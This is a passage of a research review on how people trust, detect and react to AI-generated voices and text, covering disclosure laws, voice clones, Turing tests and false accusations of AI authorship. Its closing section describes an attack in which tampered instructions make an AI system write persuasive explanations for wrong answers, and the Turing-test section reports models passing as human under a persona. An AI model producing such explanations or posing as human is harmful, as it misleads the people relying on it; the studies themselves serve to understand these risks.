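Disclosing AI use can also change how much people trust the person who used it. Schilke and Reimann (2025) studied this in 13 experiments with more than 3,000 people. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that disclosure lowered trust because it made the person's conduct seem less legitimate. Trust fell whether or not participants already suspected AI use. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) adds that it fell under both voluntary and mandatory disclosure.

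These results show that admitting to AI use can reduce trust in the person who admits it, which gives people a reason to hide it. They don't show that people rejected accurate work, since someone can trust a writer less and still believe what they wrote. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) notes a similar problem on social media, where labelled posts can attract less engagement even though users generally want platforms to label all AI-generated content. A legal duty to disclose AI use doesn't remove this incentive, and people who ignore the duty may keep the trust that others lose by complying.

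### What the law requires

The EU, California and China have all adopted disclosure rules. The EU's AI Act requires labels on certain kinds of AI-generated media and disclosure for chatbots. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. Prajod and colleagues note that the duties mostly don't cover newsrooms' editorial use of AI.

California passed its AI Transparency Act in September 2024 and later postponed its start to August 2026. According to Wittenberg and colleagues, the act provides for "clear, conspicuous" disclosures on AI-generated images, video and audio. In March 2025, China issued measures that require service providers to label AI-generated content. They took effect that September.

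Most experiments on labels used text, which California's disclosure requirements don't cover. The image experiments are a better guide to the effect of those requirements, and in them even a plain AI label made people somewhat less likely to believe a misleading post.

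## The uncanny valley and synthetic voices

Phone calls and voice messages rarely come with an AI label, so listeners have to judge by ear whether a voice is human. If almost-human voices sound eerie, that unease could help people recognize that they are listening to a machine.

The uncanny valley is a proposed drop in liking for things that are almost but not quite human. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori described it in a 1970 essay in the journal *Energy*. He suggested that people like robots more as they become more human-like, until the robots are nearly human and their remaining flaws make them eerie. Liking then falls sharply, and recovers as the likeness becomes complete. On a graph of liking against human-likeness, the fall and recovery form a valley, where Mori also placed corpses.

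Most experiments on speech have not found an uncanny valley, although *Do AI Voices Learn Social Nuances?* (2025) treats the effect as accepted for voices as well as robots.

### Why an almost-human voice might sound eerie

Researchers have proposed several causes of the valley, which lead to different predictions about voices.

People's unease may come from mismatched features. If so, a voice should sound eerie when only part of it is convincingly human, such as when a warm, natural tone is combined with badly timed pauses. Making the whole voice more robotic would then remove both the mismatch and the unease.

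People may instead dislike being unsure whether they are hearing a person or a machine. If so, the eeriest voices should be those that listeners disagree about or take longest to classify. Roger Moore's mathematical version of this account, which Romportl (2014) describes, links the valley to the "perceptual magnet effect", in which people hear a sound near a typical example of a category as closer to that example than it is. A voice with both human and mechanical features would therefore pull their perception toward both categories.

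A simpler possibility is that any atypical voice sounds wrong. People hear human voices all the time and notice small departures from the normal range. If so, a real person with a damaged voice should sound eerie even to listeners who know the person is human. The same distortion should sound less eerie in a sound people know less well, such as a cat's meow. Some researchers add an evolutionary reason, which is that an abnormal voice can be a sign of disease.

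A machine that seems to think or feel may also disturb people. This explanation predicts unease about expressive synthetic voices, but not about a hoarse human voice.

### What would count as a valley

To find a valley, researchers need voices that range from mechanical to fully human, with enough nearly human ones in between. As human-likeness increases, liking must fall at some point and then rise again. One test is to fit a cubic curve:

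liking = a + b × likeness + c × likeness² + d × likeness³

When d is positive, the curve rises, falls and rises again only if c² is greater than 3bd. Both turning points must also lie within the range of voices in the experiment. A better fit than a straight line isn't enough, because a cubic curve may flatten out without ever falling.

A steady rise in liking as voices become more human doesn't settle the question either. It could mean that voices have no uncanny valley, but Diel and Lewis (2024) point out in *Deviation from typical organic voices best explains a vocal uncanny valley* that the same pattern would appear if every voice tested fell short of the valley, if the least human voice was already at its bottom, or if the experiment had no voices inside it.

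### Tests with synthetic and damaged voices

In *The Human Takes It All*, Kühne, Fischer and Zhou (2020) asked 95 people to rate three female voices on seven-point scales. The voices came from IBM's Watson text-to-speech system, the humanoid robot Sophia and a native English speaker, and all three spoke the same five passages.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Watson | Sophia | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
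| Human-likeness of the voice | 2.72 | 3.00 | 6.51 |
| Trustworthiness of the voice | 3.30 | 3.26 | 5.82 |
| Eeriness of the speaker | 3.77 | 3.79 | 1.89 |

The researchers expected a valley, but people who thought a synthetic voice sounded more human also found the speaker less eerie. This is weak evidence against a valley because no voice had an average human-likeness rating between 3.00 and 6.51, where a valley would probably be, and the researchers fitted only straight lines. They also fitted a separate line for each synthetic voice, so the result compares different listeners' opinions of the same voice. Listeners who simply liked Sophia's voice may have rated it well on everything.

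*Is there an uncanny valley for speech?* (Ross, Corley and Lai, 2024) describes a University of Edinburgh study in which online listeners rated altered versions of synthetic speech built from one speaker's recordings. Listeners generally preferred the more realistic voices, though the trend plateaued slightly. Because every voice averaged below 50% for human-likeness, the researchers drew no conclusion about whether there is a valley. Voices with less pitch variation scored about twice as high for pleasantness and friendliness as for human-likeness, which suggests that people can like a voice that sounds clearly artificial.

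Other experiments also found no uncanny valley. Schreibelmayr and Mara (2022), in *Robot Voices in Daily Life*, describe an experiment in which 25 listeners rated 13 synthetic male voices and consistently preferred the more human-like ones. Kimura and Yotsumoto (2018), in *Auditory traits of "own voice"*, found no valley when people listened to altered versions of their own voice.

Diel and Lewis suspected that most earlier experiments had left out the voices most likely to sound eerie. They had 50 psychology students rate four kinds of voice: ordinary human voices, synthetic voices ranging from mechanical sounds to IBM's Watson, human recordings with heavily distorted pitch, and recordings of people with severe voice disorders, such as vocal fold paralysis. Across all four kinds, the graph of uncanniness against human-likeness had two valleys instead of a steady decline. One valley was for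 the distorted recordings and the other for the voice disorders. When the researchers removed these recordings, leaving only ordinary and synthetic voices, the valleys disappeared.

None of the experiments found a valley among synthetic voices alone. Their results differ only on whether voices in general produce one, which depends on whether damaged human speech is included. Diel and Lewis suggest that uncanniness may follow separate curves, falling gradually as artificial-sounding voices become more human-like and more steeply as organic-sounding voices do.

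Their results also help to choose between the explanations. Neither slow classification nor disagreement among listeners predicted uncanniness, which counts against the idea that voices are uncanny because their category is uncertain. The voices of people with disorders were much more uncanny than ordinary ones but no more ambiguous. Attributing a mind to a machine can't explain this either, because the speakers were human. In a second experiment, 35 students found distorted voices more uncanny than ordinary ones but attributed less of a mind to them.

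Atypicality fits the results best. The same distortion increased the uncanniness of human speech (d = 3.43) more than that of cats' meows (d = 2.16). However, undistorted meows already seemed more uncanny than undistorted speech, which left less room for an increase. Distortion may have bothered people partly by making speech harder to understand.

Diel and Lewis didn't vary mismatched features separately, but comments from listeners in Kühne and colleagues' study suggest that such mismatches matter too. One listener felt uncomfortable when a computer voice claimed to have "loved" something, and another noticed that the intonation clashed with the meaning.

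### Clones that pass for human

Watson and Sophia are now old technology. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) tested newer voices from ElevenLabs to find out whether synthetic voices can sound more human than real ones. Some researchers had found this effect, called hyperrealism, for AI-generated faces.

The researchers took recordings of 40 people, each reading a sentence aloud. They cloned each speaker's voice from about four minutes of other recordings. They also created 40 generic AI voices, which matched the speakers in gender and accent but didn't imitate anyone. Three groups of 50 UK listeners heard different combinations of these voices and judged whether each was human or AI-generated.

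| Voices the group heard | Human recordings judged human | Clones judged human | Generic AI voices judged human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and generic AI | 81% | – | 41% |
| Human and clones | 62% | 58% | – |
| All three | 72% | 70% | 39% |

Listeners could hardly tell cloned voices from human ones. Their average d′, which measures how well they distinguished the two, was 0.10 in the second group and 0.13 in the third. Only the third group's score differed significantly from zero, and both scores were too low for the ability to be useful in practice.

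Overall, clones didn't sound more human than people, so there was no hyperrealism effect, but this doesn't show that the two sounded equally human. If listeners judged 62% of human recordings to be human, the figure for clones could be anywhere from about 50% to 65%, given the statistical uncertainty. Some individual clones sounded more real than their originals, but each voice spoke only one sentence and the researchers didn't formally test these differences.

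Generic voices were easier to identify, with an average d′ of 1.30 in the first group. The paper gives 2.93 for the third group, but its percentages imply about 0.9. Queen Mary University of London, where Lavan works, announced the study under the headline *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices*. This claim is close to true of the clones but not of the generic voices. In the announcement, Lavan said that making the clones took minimal expertise and "almost no money".

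Every group heard the same human recordings, but listeners judged 81% of them human when they heard them alongside generic synthetic voices and only 62% when they heard them alongside clones. Lavan and colleagues suggest that the convincing clones made people second-guess themselves. If so, better synthetic speech makes listeners both easier to fool and more suspicious of real people.

The researchers removed breaths, hesitations and background noise from all the recordings. This stopped obvious flaws from deciding the result but also took away signs of a real speaker. Breathing helped make the human voice sound natural to Kühne and colleagues' participants. The listeners also didn't know any of the speakers, and someone familiar with a voice may be harder to fool.

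The first two groups rated each voice from 0 to 100 on how dominant and how trustworthy it sounded, before learning that any of the voices were artificial.

| Comparison | Dominance, AI | Dominance, human | Trustworthiness, AI | Trustworthiness, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI and human | 58.1 | 40.4 | 57.9 | 53.8 |
| Clones and human | 49.4 | 44.0 | 58.9 | 57.1 |

Both kinds of AI voice sounded more dominant than the human recordings. Only the generic voices sounded significantly more trustworthy, and the difference was small. This result is still surprising because listeners could usually identify the generic voices as artificial. They evidently didn't need to think a voice was human to find it trustworthy. These ratings are first impressions of a speaker reading a neutral sentence, and they don't show whether anyone would believe a claim or follow advice.

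### Newer voices and larger samples

In most studies since then, listeners have found the best synthetic voices hard to distinguish from human ones. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which people correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time. In *Finding the Human Voice in AI* (Bakkouche, McGhee and colleagues, 2025), listeners rated ElevenLabs clones about as natural as human speech, but rated clones from two other systems lower.

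The largest study, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people on speech from 138 systems. Its results can be compared with those of a 2021 study of older systems.

| | Fakes correctly identified | Genuine speech correctly identified | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 study | 72.9% | 72.7% | 1.21 | 0.00 |
| 2026 study | 71.2% | 64.1% | 0.92 | 0.10 |

People seem to detect fake recordings almost as often as before, but they are now worse at telling fakes from genuine speech and lean slightly towards calling any recording fake. If synthetic speech has become more convincing and listeners more suspicious, the two changes would roughly cancel out in how often listeners detect fakes, but both would make them mistake more genuine recordings for fakes. The comparison isn't exact, because the studies used different systems and participants.

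Evidence on hyperrealism is mixed. In *The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors*, a study of mindfulness exercises, participants were more likely to rate AI voices as human when they were not labeled as AI. The paper interprets this as a possible sign of hyperrealism and suggests that a calm synthetic voice may suit such exercises especially well. The effect may not be general even for faces, since *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* reports that people judged real faces to be real more often than they did faces from a newer kind of image generator.

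People who mistake synthetic voices for human ones may still like them less. Max Planck Society's *How attractive do AI voices sound?* describes a study of 75 people who often mistook synthetic voices for human but found them less attractive on average. By contrast, Radio Ink's *Majority of Radio Listeners Unbothered By AI Voices On-Air* (2026) reports nearly identical ratings of trust and likability for a professional voice actor and an AI version. Each of the 1,326 participants in that industry study heard only one version, but the study covered just two short scripts. A cheerful station promotion is also much less demanding to voice than a conversation.

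### What makes a voice sound trustworthy

Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann (2025), in *Evaluating trustworthiness across ethnically diverse human and commercial synthesised voices*, found that the same acoustic features influenced how trustworthy human and synthetic voices sounded. These features included speech rate, average pitch, the balance of clear tone and noise in the voice, and jitter and shimmer, which are tiny irregularities in pitch and loudness from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next.

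Synthetic voices sounded more trustworthy than people speaking neutrally, but less trustworthy than people trying to sound trustworthy. This may explain the small advantage of the generic voices in Lavan and colleagues' study, where the human speakers were only reading sentences aloud. A commercial synthetic voice might not sound more trustworthy than a good salesperson.

Jitter and shimmer also help a voice sound natural. Fan and Liu, in *When Machines Speak with Feeling*, had 38 people listen to emotional sentences in Mandarin. Both features correlated strongly with ratings of naturalness (r of about 0.73 and 0.76), which suggests that a voice can be too smooth. However, the researchers didn't vary the features directly, so other differences between the human and AI recordings may account for part of the correlation.

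In Fan and Liu's second experiment, which had 53 participants, listeners' beliefs about whether a speaker was human had a large effect on trust. One group thought all the voices were human and the other thought all were AI, although both heard a mixture. Those who thought the voices were human gave trust ratings 1.16 points higher on a seven-point scale. They also said they were more willing to donate or follow advice, but the experiment didn't require them to do either.

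Small details of pronunciation may matter too. In *Kind is the Opposite of Competent*, Ross, Hall-Lew and colleagues examined synthetic voices described as having different personalities. "Competent" and "confident" voices pronounced a t between vowels with a puff of air, while "kind" and "warm" ones used a quick sound closer to a d, as many Americans do in "water".

These findings don't show that people can hear honesty in a voice. In Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues' study, listeners of every ethnic group rated white speakers as more trustworthy than Black or South Asian speakers. *Can conceptual beliefs shape impressions from voices?* (Irvine and Lavan, 2026) found that impressions of voices follow people's general beliefs about which traits go together. Someone who believes competent people tend to be trustworthy will probably hear both qualities in the same voice. The pattern was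 similar for ordinary human voices, voices with disorders and AI voices, even though listeners knew when they were hearing AI.

First impressions also don't necessarily affect persuasion. *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI callers discussed politics with 4,300 US adults. Male-sounding and female-sounding callers were about equally persuasive.

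### Whether unease still works as a warning

Unease can help listeners recognize synthetic voices only if those voices cause more of it than human voices do. In Kühne and colleagues' study, which ran in 2018 and 2019, listeners found the synthetic voice Watson eerier than the human speaker by about 1.5 standard deviations. But Watson also sounded so artificial that listeners hardly needed unease to tell that it was synthetic.

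Unease no longer seems to help people detect good voice clones. The evidence is indirect, because Lavan and colleagues didn't ask how eerie the voices sounded. But listeners did little better than guessing at which voices were clones, and if the clones had made them noticeably uneasy, they could have used that feeling to pick them out. The generic voices show that people can recognize a voice as artificial without being put off by it.

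Unease can also make people suspicious of the wrong speaker. In Diel and Lewis's first experiment, people with voice disorders sounded far more uncanny than the synthetic voices did. A listener who treated eeriness as a sign of AI would have suspected those people before the synthetic voices.

A pleasant voice may make people less careful. *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks*, from the University of Kansas, reports that human-like voices made people enjoy using voice assistants more, which lowered the security risk they perceived.

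Listeners can look for more specific clues. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), three people compared real recordings with synthetic versions of the same words. They noticed the clones tended to keep a steady speaking rate, and some mentioned flatter emotion and missing breaths or microphone noise. But someone answering the phone has no real recording to compare with, and anyone can add background noise to a synthetic voice.

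Some of the clues people use to recognize synthetic voices are already unreliable. Participants in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) heard 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls and did worse than chance at telling AI voices from human ones. They relied largely on hesitations, pauses and expressiveness, which software can increasingly imitate. Brief training may not help either. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, it changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech but didn't make them any better at identifying it.

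## How people judge whether writing is human

Readers have only the words to help them judge whether a text is human, while listeners can judge a voice by its pitch, pauses and breathing. When a text has no AI label, most people do little better than chance at guessing whether a human wrote it, but a few are very accurate.

### Early tests with online profiles

In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) reported six experiments in which 4,600 people tried to tell whether a person or an AI had written self-descriptions like those in job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb listings. Some came from real websites and the rest from language models that predate ChatGPT. In the three main experiments, people identified the source correctly 50% to 52% of the time. Paying them for accuracy (51.6%) or telling them after each answer whether they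 were right (51.2%) made little difference.

They agreed with each other slightly more often than chance, though, so they weren't answering at random. They shared rules of thumb, most of which were useless or backwards.

| Feature of the profile | What readers took it for | What it indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical passages | AI | AI |
| Repetition | AI | AI |
| Grammar mistakes | AI | A human |
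| Long words and rare word pairs | AI | A human |
| First-person speech and family topics | A human | Neither |

A separate group judged only whether each profile was nonsensical or repetitive, and a simple rule based on their answers identified the source 58.8% of the time. People who judged the source directly were right 51.7% of the time. Readers could see some useful signs, but they also relied on misleading ones.

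Anyone who knows these rules of thumb can exploit them by selecting AI text that matches people's expectations, without needing a better model. In three further experiments, Jakesch and colleagues selected AI profiles that a classifier predicted people would take for human. Readers judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles people had written. That gives a d′ of about −0.36, so readers would have done better by reversing their answers.

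### Readers who know what to look for

Later work found people who are good at judging whether writing is human. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to judge magazine and newspaper articles. People had written half of the first 60 articles, and GPT-4o had written the other half using the same headlines. Five of the freelancers often used language models for writing, while the other four didn't use them for writing at all.

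| | Didn't write with AI | Often wrote with AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles identified | 56.7% | 92.7% |
| Human articles wrongly called AI | about 52% | 3.3% |
| d′ | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| Average confidence (out of 5) | 4.03 | 4.39 |

The inexperienced readers were almost as confident as the experienced ones, so a reader's certainty says little about whether they can tell.

The five experienced readers then judged four more batches, which included paraphrased articles and articles by newer models. For the last batch, the researchers asked the readers which clues they used, then told OpenAI's o1-pro to avoid those clues. The readers' majority vote was wrong on one of all 300 articles. Of the automatic detectors that Russell and colleagues tested, only the commercial program Pangram did about as well.

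The experienced readers looked for words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", along with vaguely optimistic endings and quotations that all sounded like the same person. The inexperienced readers suspected any fancy word or neutral tone. They also thought AI makes more grammar mistakes than people do, when it makes fewer.

The experienced readers were less reliable individually than by majority vote. One took slang and contractions as signs of human writing, and caught only 5 of the 30 articles by o1-pro and none of the 30 in the last batch. Another, who had never used Anthropic's Claude, wrongly accused 30% of the human authors in the batch containing Claude's articles of using AI.

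The experiment had only nine readers, so it can't show how common this skill is, but it does suggest that the skill comes from experience. Russell and colleagues found the first skilled reader by chance, then recruited four others with similar backgrounds, and all four did about as well. Those backgrounds included editing and copywriting, however, so practice with prose may matter as much as practice with AI. The models date from 2024, and a reader who has learned one model's patterns may have to learn new ones for the next.

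Newer models still leave signs in their writing, whether or not people notice them. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 named the right AI lab for 971 of 973 texts, nearly all of them longer than 500 words. But it attributed almost every text by the newer Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude.

### Conversations with a hidden machine

In a conversation, people can ask questions instead of just reading. The Turing test, proposed by the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950, is based on this. An interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a machine, which both try to seem human, and then says which is the person. If the interrogator can't tell, the machine passes.

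In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran 1,023 five-minute games with students and online workers. Some models received only basic instructions and background information. Others also received the persona of a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. A later experiment with 205 online workers used 15-minute games. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human.

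| Machine | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. They would have picked it about 50% of the time if they couldn't tell it from a person, so they were noticing a difference but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. GPT-4.5's persona, an introverted 19-year-old, matched their idea of a human better than the real humans did. The real humans were not coached, and Jones and Bergen suggest that they might have done equally well if they had played the same persona.

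People also judge writing by how they expect a machine to behave. Some interrogators judged the chatbot ELIZA to be human because it was unhelpful, and one didn't think an AI would be so rude.

Interrogators most often made small talk, doing so in 61% of games. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective, probably because models are trained on so much text about subjects like love and the weather. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or tried to override the machine's instructions. But few people did this, and those who did may have been better judges whatever they typed.

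Interrogators who often used chatbots were no more accurate, which seems to contradict Russell and colleagues. But asking a chatbot questions is different from regularly editing its prose. The messages were also limited to 300 characters, which leaves little room for formulaic paragraphs, and the persona hid the model's usual style. Without the persona, interrogators correctly identified GPT-4.5 as the AI in nearly two-thirds of games. People may recognise the way chatbots normally write but have few clues once someone tells the chatbot to write differently.

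Training can have a similar effect to instructions. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) describes a model trained to write like real users. Human judges picked its chat messages over the real ones 57% of the time.

### Slang, local knowledge and friendship

Passing as human should be harder for a model in Finnish than in English, since models are trained on much less Finnish and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, predicted that Finns would recognize ChatGPT 5.2 as a machine. The researchers asked the model to write its own instructions for passing as human, then had 36 people question it alongside another participant. Of the 36, 17 identified the human, 16 mistook the machine for the human and 3 were undecided.

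The researchers score such results as follows:

identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

The score was 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With so few judges, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.30 to 0.36, so the test could have missed a moderate ability to identify the machine's writing.

The judges explained their choice after each question, and their reasons are more informative than the overall score. Judgements based on language had a ratio of −0.35, compared with 0.14 for those based on a respondent's memories, tastes and feelings. In 23 cases, the judge took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and 2 of those judgements were correct and 15 were wrong.

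In one exchange, a judge asked what advice the respondents would give their 10-year-old selves. One respondent recommended starting exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge chose the other, whose advice was blander, as the human because of a missing comma and a colloquial verb form. Informality also misled one of the experienced readers in the American article study. Models can easily imitate it, and the instructions that ChatGPT wrote for itself included incomplete sentences and everyday expressions.

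Specialised experience may be harder to fake. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but was unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training.

Knowing the person being imitated should make a machine even easier to spot. In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), a machine imitated one of the researchers, using ten years of that researcher's messages. Friends and colleagues chatted with both and correctly picked the researcher in 13 of 20 rounds. With so few rounds, the true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%, so they may have been guessing. Wellyanto and colleagues also cite a study in which imitations did far better with strangers than with acquaintances.

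People may still find it easier to tell humans from machines in speech than in text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges of spoken conversations were right 73% of the time.

### When people suspect a human writer

Readers who look for AI will sometimes accuse a person. How often an accusation is right depends on the reader's skill and on how much of the text in question AI really wrote:

share of accusations that are right = (a × D) / (a × D + (1 − a) × E)

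Here a is the share of texts written by AI, D is the share of AI texts that the reader detects, and E is the share of human texts that the reader mistakes for AI. The table applies this to the two groups of freelancers.

| Share of texts by AI | Accusations that are right, inexperienced readers | Accusations that are right, experienced readers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 88% |
| 2% | 2% | 36% |

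An inexperienced reader's accusation that a text is AI-generated is almost worthless as evidence. If AI texts were rare, even skilled readers' accusations would mostly be wrong, but AI texts may not be rare everywhere. *The rise of AI suspicion* (De Vos, 2026) mentions an analysis claiming that one in five Kindle e-books, randomly selected from a large dataset, contained more than 25% AI-generated text. That figure also depends on a detector's accuracy.

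Some writers may attract more suspicion than others. In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) asked participants to assess fictional freelancers, each with a name, a photograph and a sample press release. Participants knew that the freelancers might have used AI. Humans had written all the press releases, but the researchers edited half of them to sound more like AI, for example by changing "friendly villagers" to "affable villagers".

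| Comparison | Share suspected of using AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 42.2% and 35.3% | Significant, with the gap mainly in the AI-like texts |
| White and Black men | 40.2% and 37.2% | Not significant |
| East Asian and White men | 42.0% and 35.1% | Significant, but not once the analysis included writing style |

The differences between groups were small compared with the overall level of suspicion. In every group, more than a third of the judgements were false accusations, though the AI-like edits and the warning about AI probably raised that share.

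Participants who were confident that a freelancer hadn't used AI rated their likelihood of hiring that person at about 75 out of 100, compared with about 40 when they were confident that the freelancer had. The drop was similar for every group. This difference probably overstates the effect of suspicion, because Kadoma and colleagues measured suspicion rather than assigning it at random. Someone who finds a press release clumsy may both suspect AI and refuse to hire the writer.

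Outside experiments, people often begin to suspect a text because detection software flags it. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector from 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people as AI-generated, and 1.5% of posts from general forums. When they cut longer posts to 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The gap is real but amounts to four or five posts in a thousand, and the detector is far older than those that schools and publishers use now. The result also doesn't show that human readers make the same mistake, although some autistic writers report that readers do.

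Chambers and Kelley also cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of US teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork. Black teenagers were twice as likely to report this as White or Latino teenagers. Kadoma and colleagues found no such racial difference, but their participants read press releases by people they didn't know, whereas a teacher already has expectations of each student, which may influence whose essay seems too good. The survey relies on teenagers' own reports, so it can't show how many of the accusations were false.

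A publishing dispute in November 2026 shows how quickly suspicion can harm a writer. According to Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026), a British publisher ran Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's first novel through Pangram, which flagged it as possibly AI-written. Her agent then withdrew the book from publishers. Entangled Text, which publishes guides to writing with AI, also says that foreign deals were reportedly falling through, including a two-book deal in Germany. Mertens denies using AI and says in The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* that she has drafts, handwritten notes and research to prove it.

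Nobody has publicly established who wrote the novel, so the accusation hasn't been proven false. In the test by Russell and colleagues, the standard version of Pangram caught 98% of AI articles and wrongly flagged 2% of human ones. At those rates, if AI had written 2% of the manuscripts that publishers receive, half of the flagged manuscripts would be by humans. If it had written 20%, about 8% would be. Pangram has probably changed since then, and a novel gives it far more text to analyze than an article. Still, a flag is a reason to ask for drafts, but the author lost her agent's backing while the evidence was still in dispute.

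### Whether text has an uncanny valley

Readers who dislike AI writing sometimes describe it as creepy. An uncanny valley in text would have to come from the words themselves or from the mind readers imagine behind them, because text has no face or voice that could be slightly wrong.

The best-known evidence for the second possibility comes from Gray and Wegner, who in 2012 gave people written descriptions of a powerful computer. People found the computer more unnerving when it was described as able to feel emotions such as fear than when it was described as able to plan and act for itself. They were also uneasy about a man who supposedly couldn't feel anything. Gray and Wegner concluded that people expect humans to have feelings and machines to lack them, and are disturbed when either expectation fails.

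In a 2017 study, Stein and Ohler showed people the same virtual-reality scene, in which two digital characters had an emotional conversation. Viewers found it eerier when they believed the characters were computer-controlled and had produced the conversation on their own than when they believed people were behind it.

Both experiments show that a belief about a machine's mind can cause unease when nothing else changes. But neither shows an uncanny valley, since neither varied how human the language was. Both also predate widely available chatbots that discuss feelings fluently, and people may since have got used to them. In the break-up experiment by Festor and colleagues, people rated GPT-4's messages above human ones even when the messages were correctly labelled.

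*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled 146 studies of people who interacted with a human or with a chatbot, robot or virtual character that performed equally well. People liked the artificial partners less and saw them as less capable of intentional action. They didn't find the interactions significantly less pleasant, but the evidence for no difference was ambiguous. The average could also hide an uncanny valley, where people like almost-human machines less than crude ones, because it combines both kinds.

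In a 2019 experiment by Ciechanowski and colleagues, people found a plain text chatbot less uncanny than one with an animated, talking avatar, and felt less negative about it. This suggests that the unease came mostly from the face and voice. The study was small and compared only two chatbots, so it can't show how people's reactions change as text becomes more human.

People may also prefer chatbots not to sound human, even if they don't find human-sounding ones eerie. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) measured how human-like the tone of models' answers was in existing collections of user preferences, and found that users in many contexts preferred the less human-like answer. Someone who wants a recipe, for example, may find chattiness a waste of time.

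Much of the dislike of AI prose seems to be boredom or contempt. The experienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study complained that AI articles were safe and unsurprising. One responded to a string of clichés at the end of an article with "Hello, AI" and felt sorry for the model, imagining that it must find such writing dreary.

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* examines 863 reviews that gave Amazon bestsellers three stars or fewer. Reviewers suspected AI in 4.4% of all the reviews and in 35.1% of those for books about generative AI. Some cited concrete evidence, such as passages that looked like pasted ChatGPT responses or an author who didn't seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as an insult for generic writing. Reviewers who mentioned AI authorship also complained much more about shallow content than other critical reviewers did (d = 0.90).

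If formulaic prose bores readers, they should like AI writing more as it becomes less formulaic and more human. If they find AI writing eerie, they should instead like it least when it is almost human. The complaints in these reviews fit boredom better, although the reviewers were explaining a low rating for a book and had no particular reason to mention eeriness.

There is very little evidence for a valley-shaped curve in text. None of these studies measured eeriness across writing that ranged from mechanical to fully human. The Turing tests by Jones and Bergen came closest to covering that range, since interrogators took the machine for the human 21% to 73% of the time, depending on the machine. But the published results don't report eeriness. A proper test would also have to ask about eeriness separately from quality.

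## How trust can be raised on purpose

Most of the over-trust described so far is unplanned. Fluent, confident text persuades readers even when it is wrong. Someone who wants people to accept a wrong answer can create the same trust deliberately by changing the text around it. Companies can also win trust for their chatbots by making them agreeable, without meaning to mislead anyone.

### Explanations written to sell a wrong answer

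Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, imagine an attacker who can't change an AI system's answer but controls the explanation that appears with it. In a hospital, the attacker might tamper with the instructions that set the style of a clinical tool's explanations. In a financial app, they might rewrite the text before it reaches the customer's screen. The result is an adversarial explanation, meaning one written to make people accept a wrong AI answer. Fan and colleagues measure its success like this:

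trust miscalibration gap = average trust with the adversarial explanation − average trust with the benign explanation

In the experiment, adversarial explanations argued for wrong answers and benign ones argued for right answers. A gap near zero means people trusted wrong answers about as much as right ones, and a positive gap means they trusted the wrong ones more.

Each of the 205 participants saw 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI system's answer and a short explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they mainly based the rating on. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, wrote the explanations, and the researchers threw out the least convincing ones, as a careful attacker would.

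In about 65% of cases, people said they had relied on the explanation. Average trust in those cases was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.25). When people said they had used their own knowledge, average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that trust was equal, but any difference in the first group was probably small. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.16 points. The true interval is somewhat wider because the analysis treats one person's 40 ratings as if they came from 40 people.

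A bigger problem is that people named the basis for their rating after seeing the answer. Someone who spots a mistake will naturally credit their own knowledge, which takes that rating out of the explanation group. The remaining ratings come mostly from people who couldn't tell whether the answer was wrong, so it's unsurprising that they look alike. Across all ratings, people trusted wrong answers about 0.37 points less than right ones, so they noticed something, but not much. Although three-quarters of the answers were wrong, average trust fell only from about 4.9 to 4.5 over the session.

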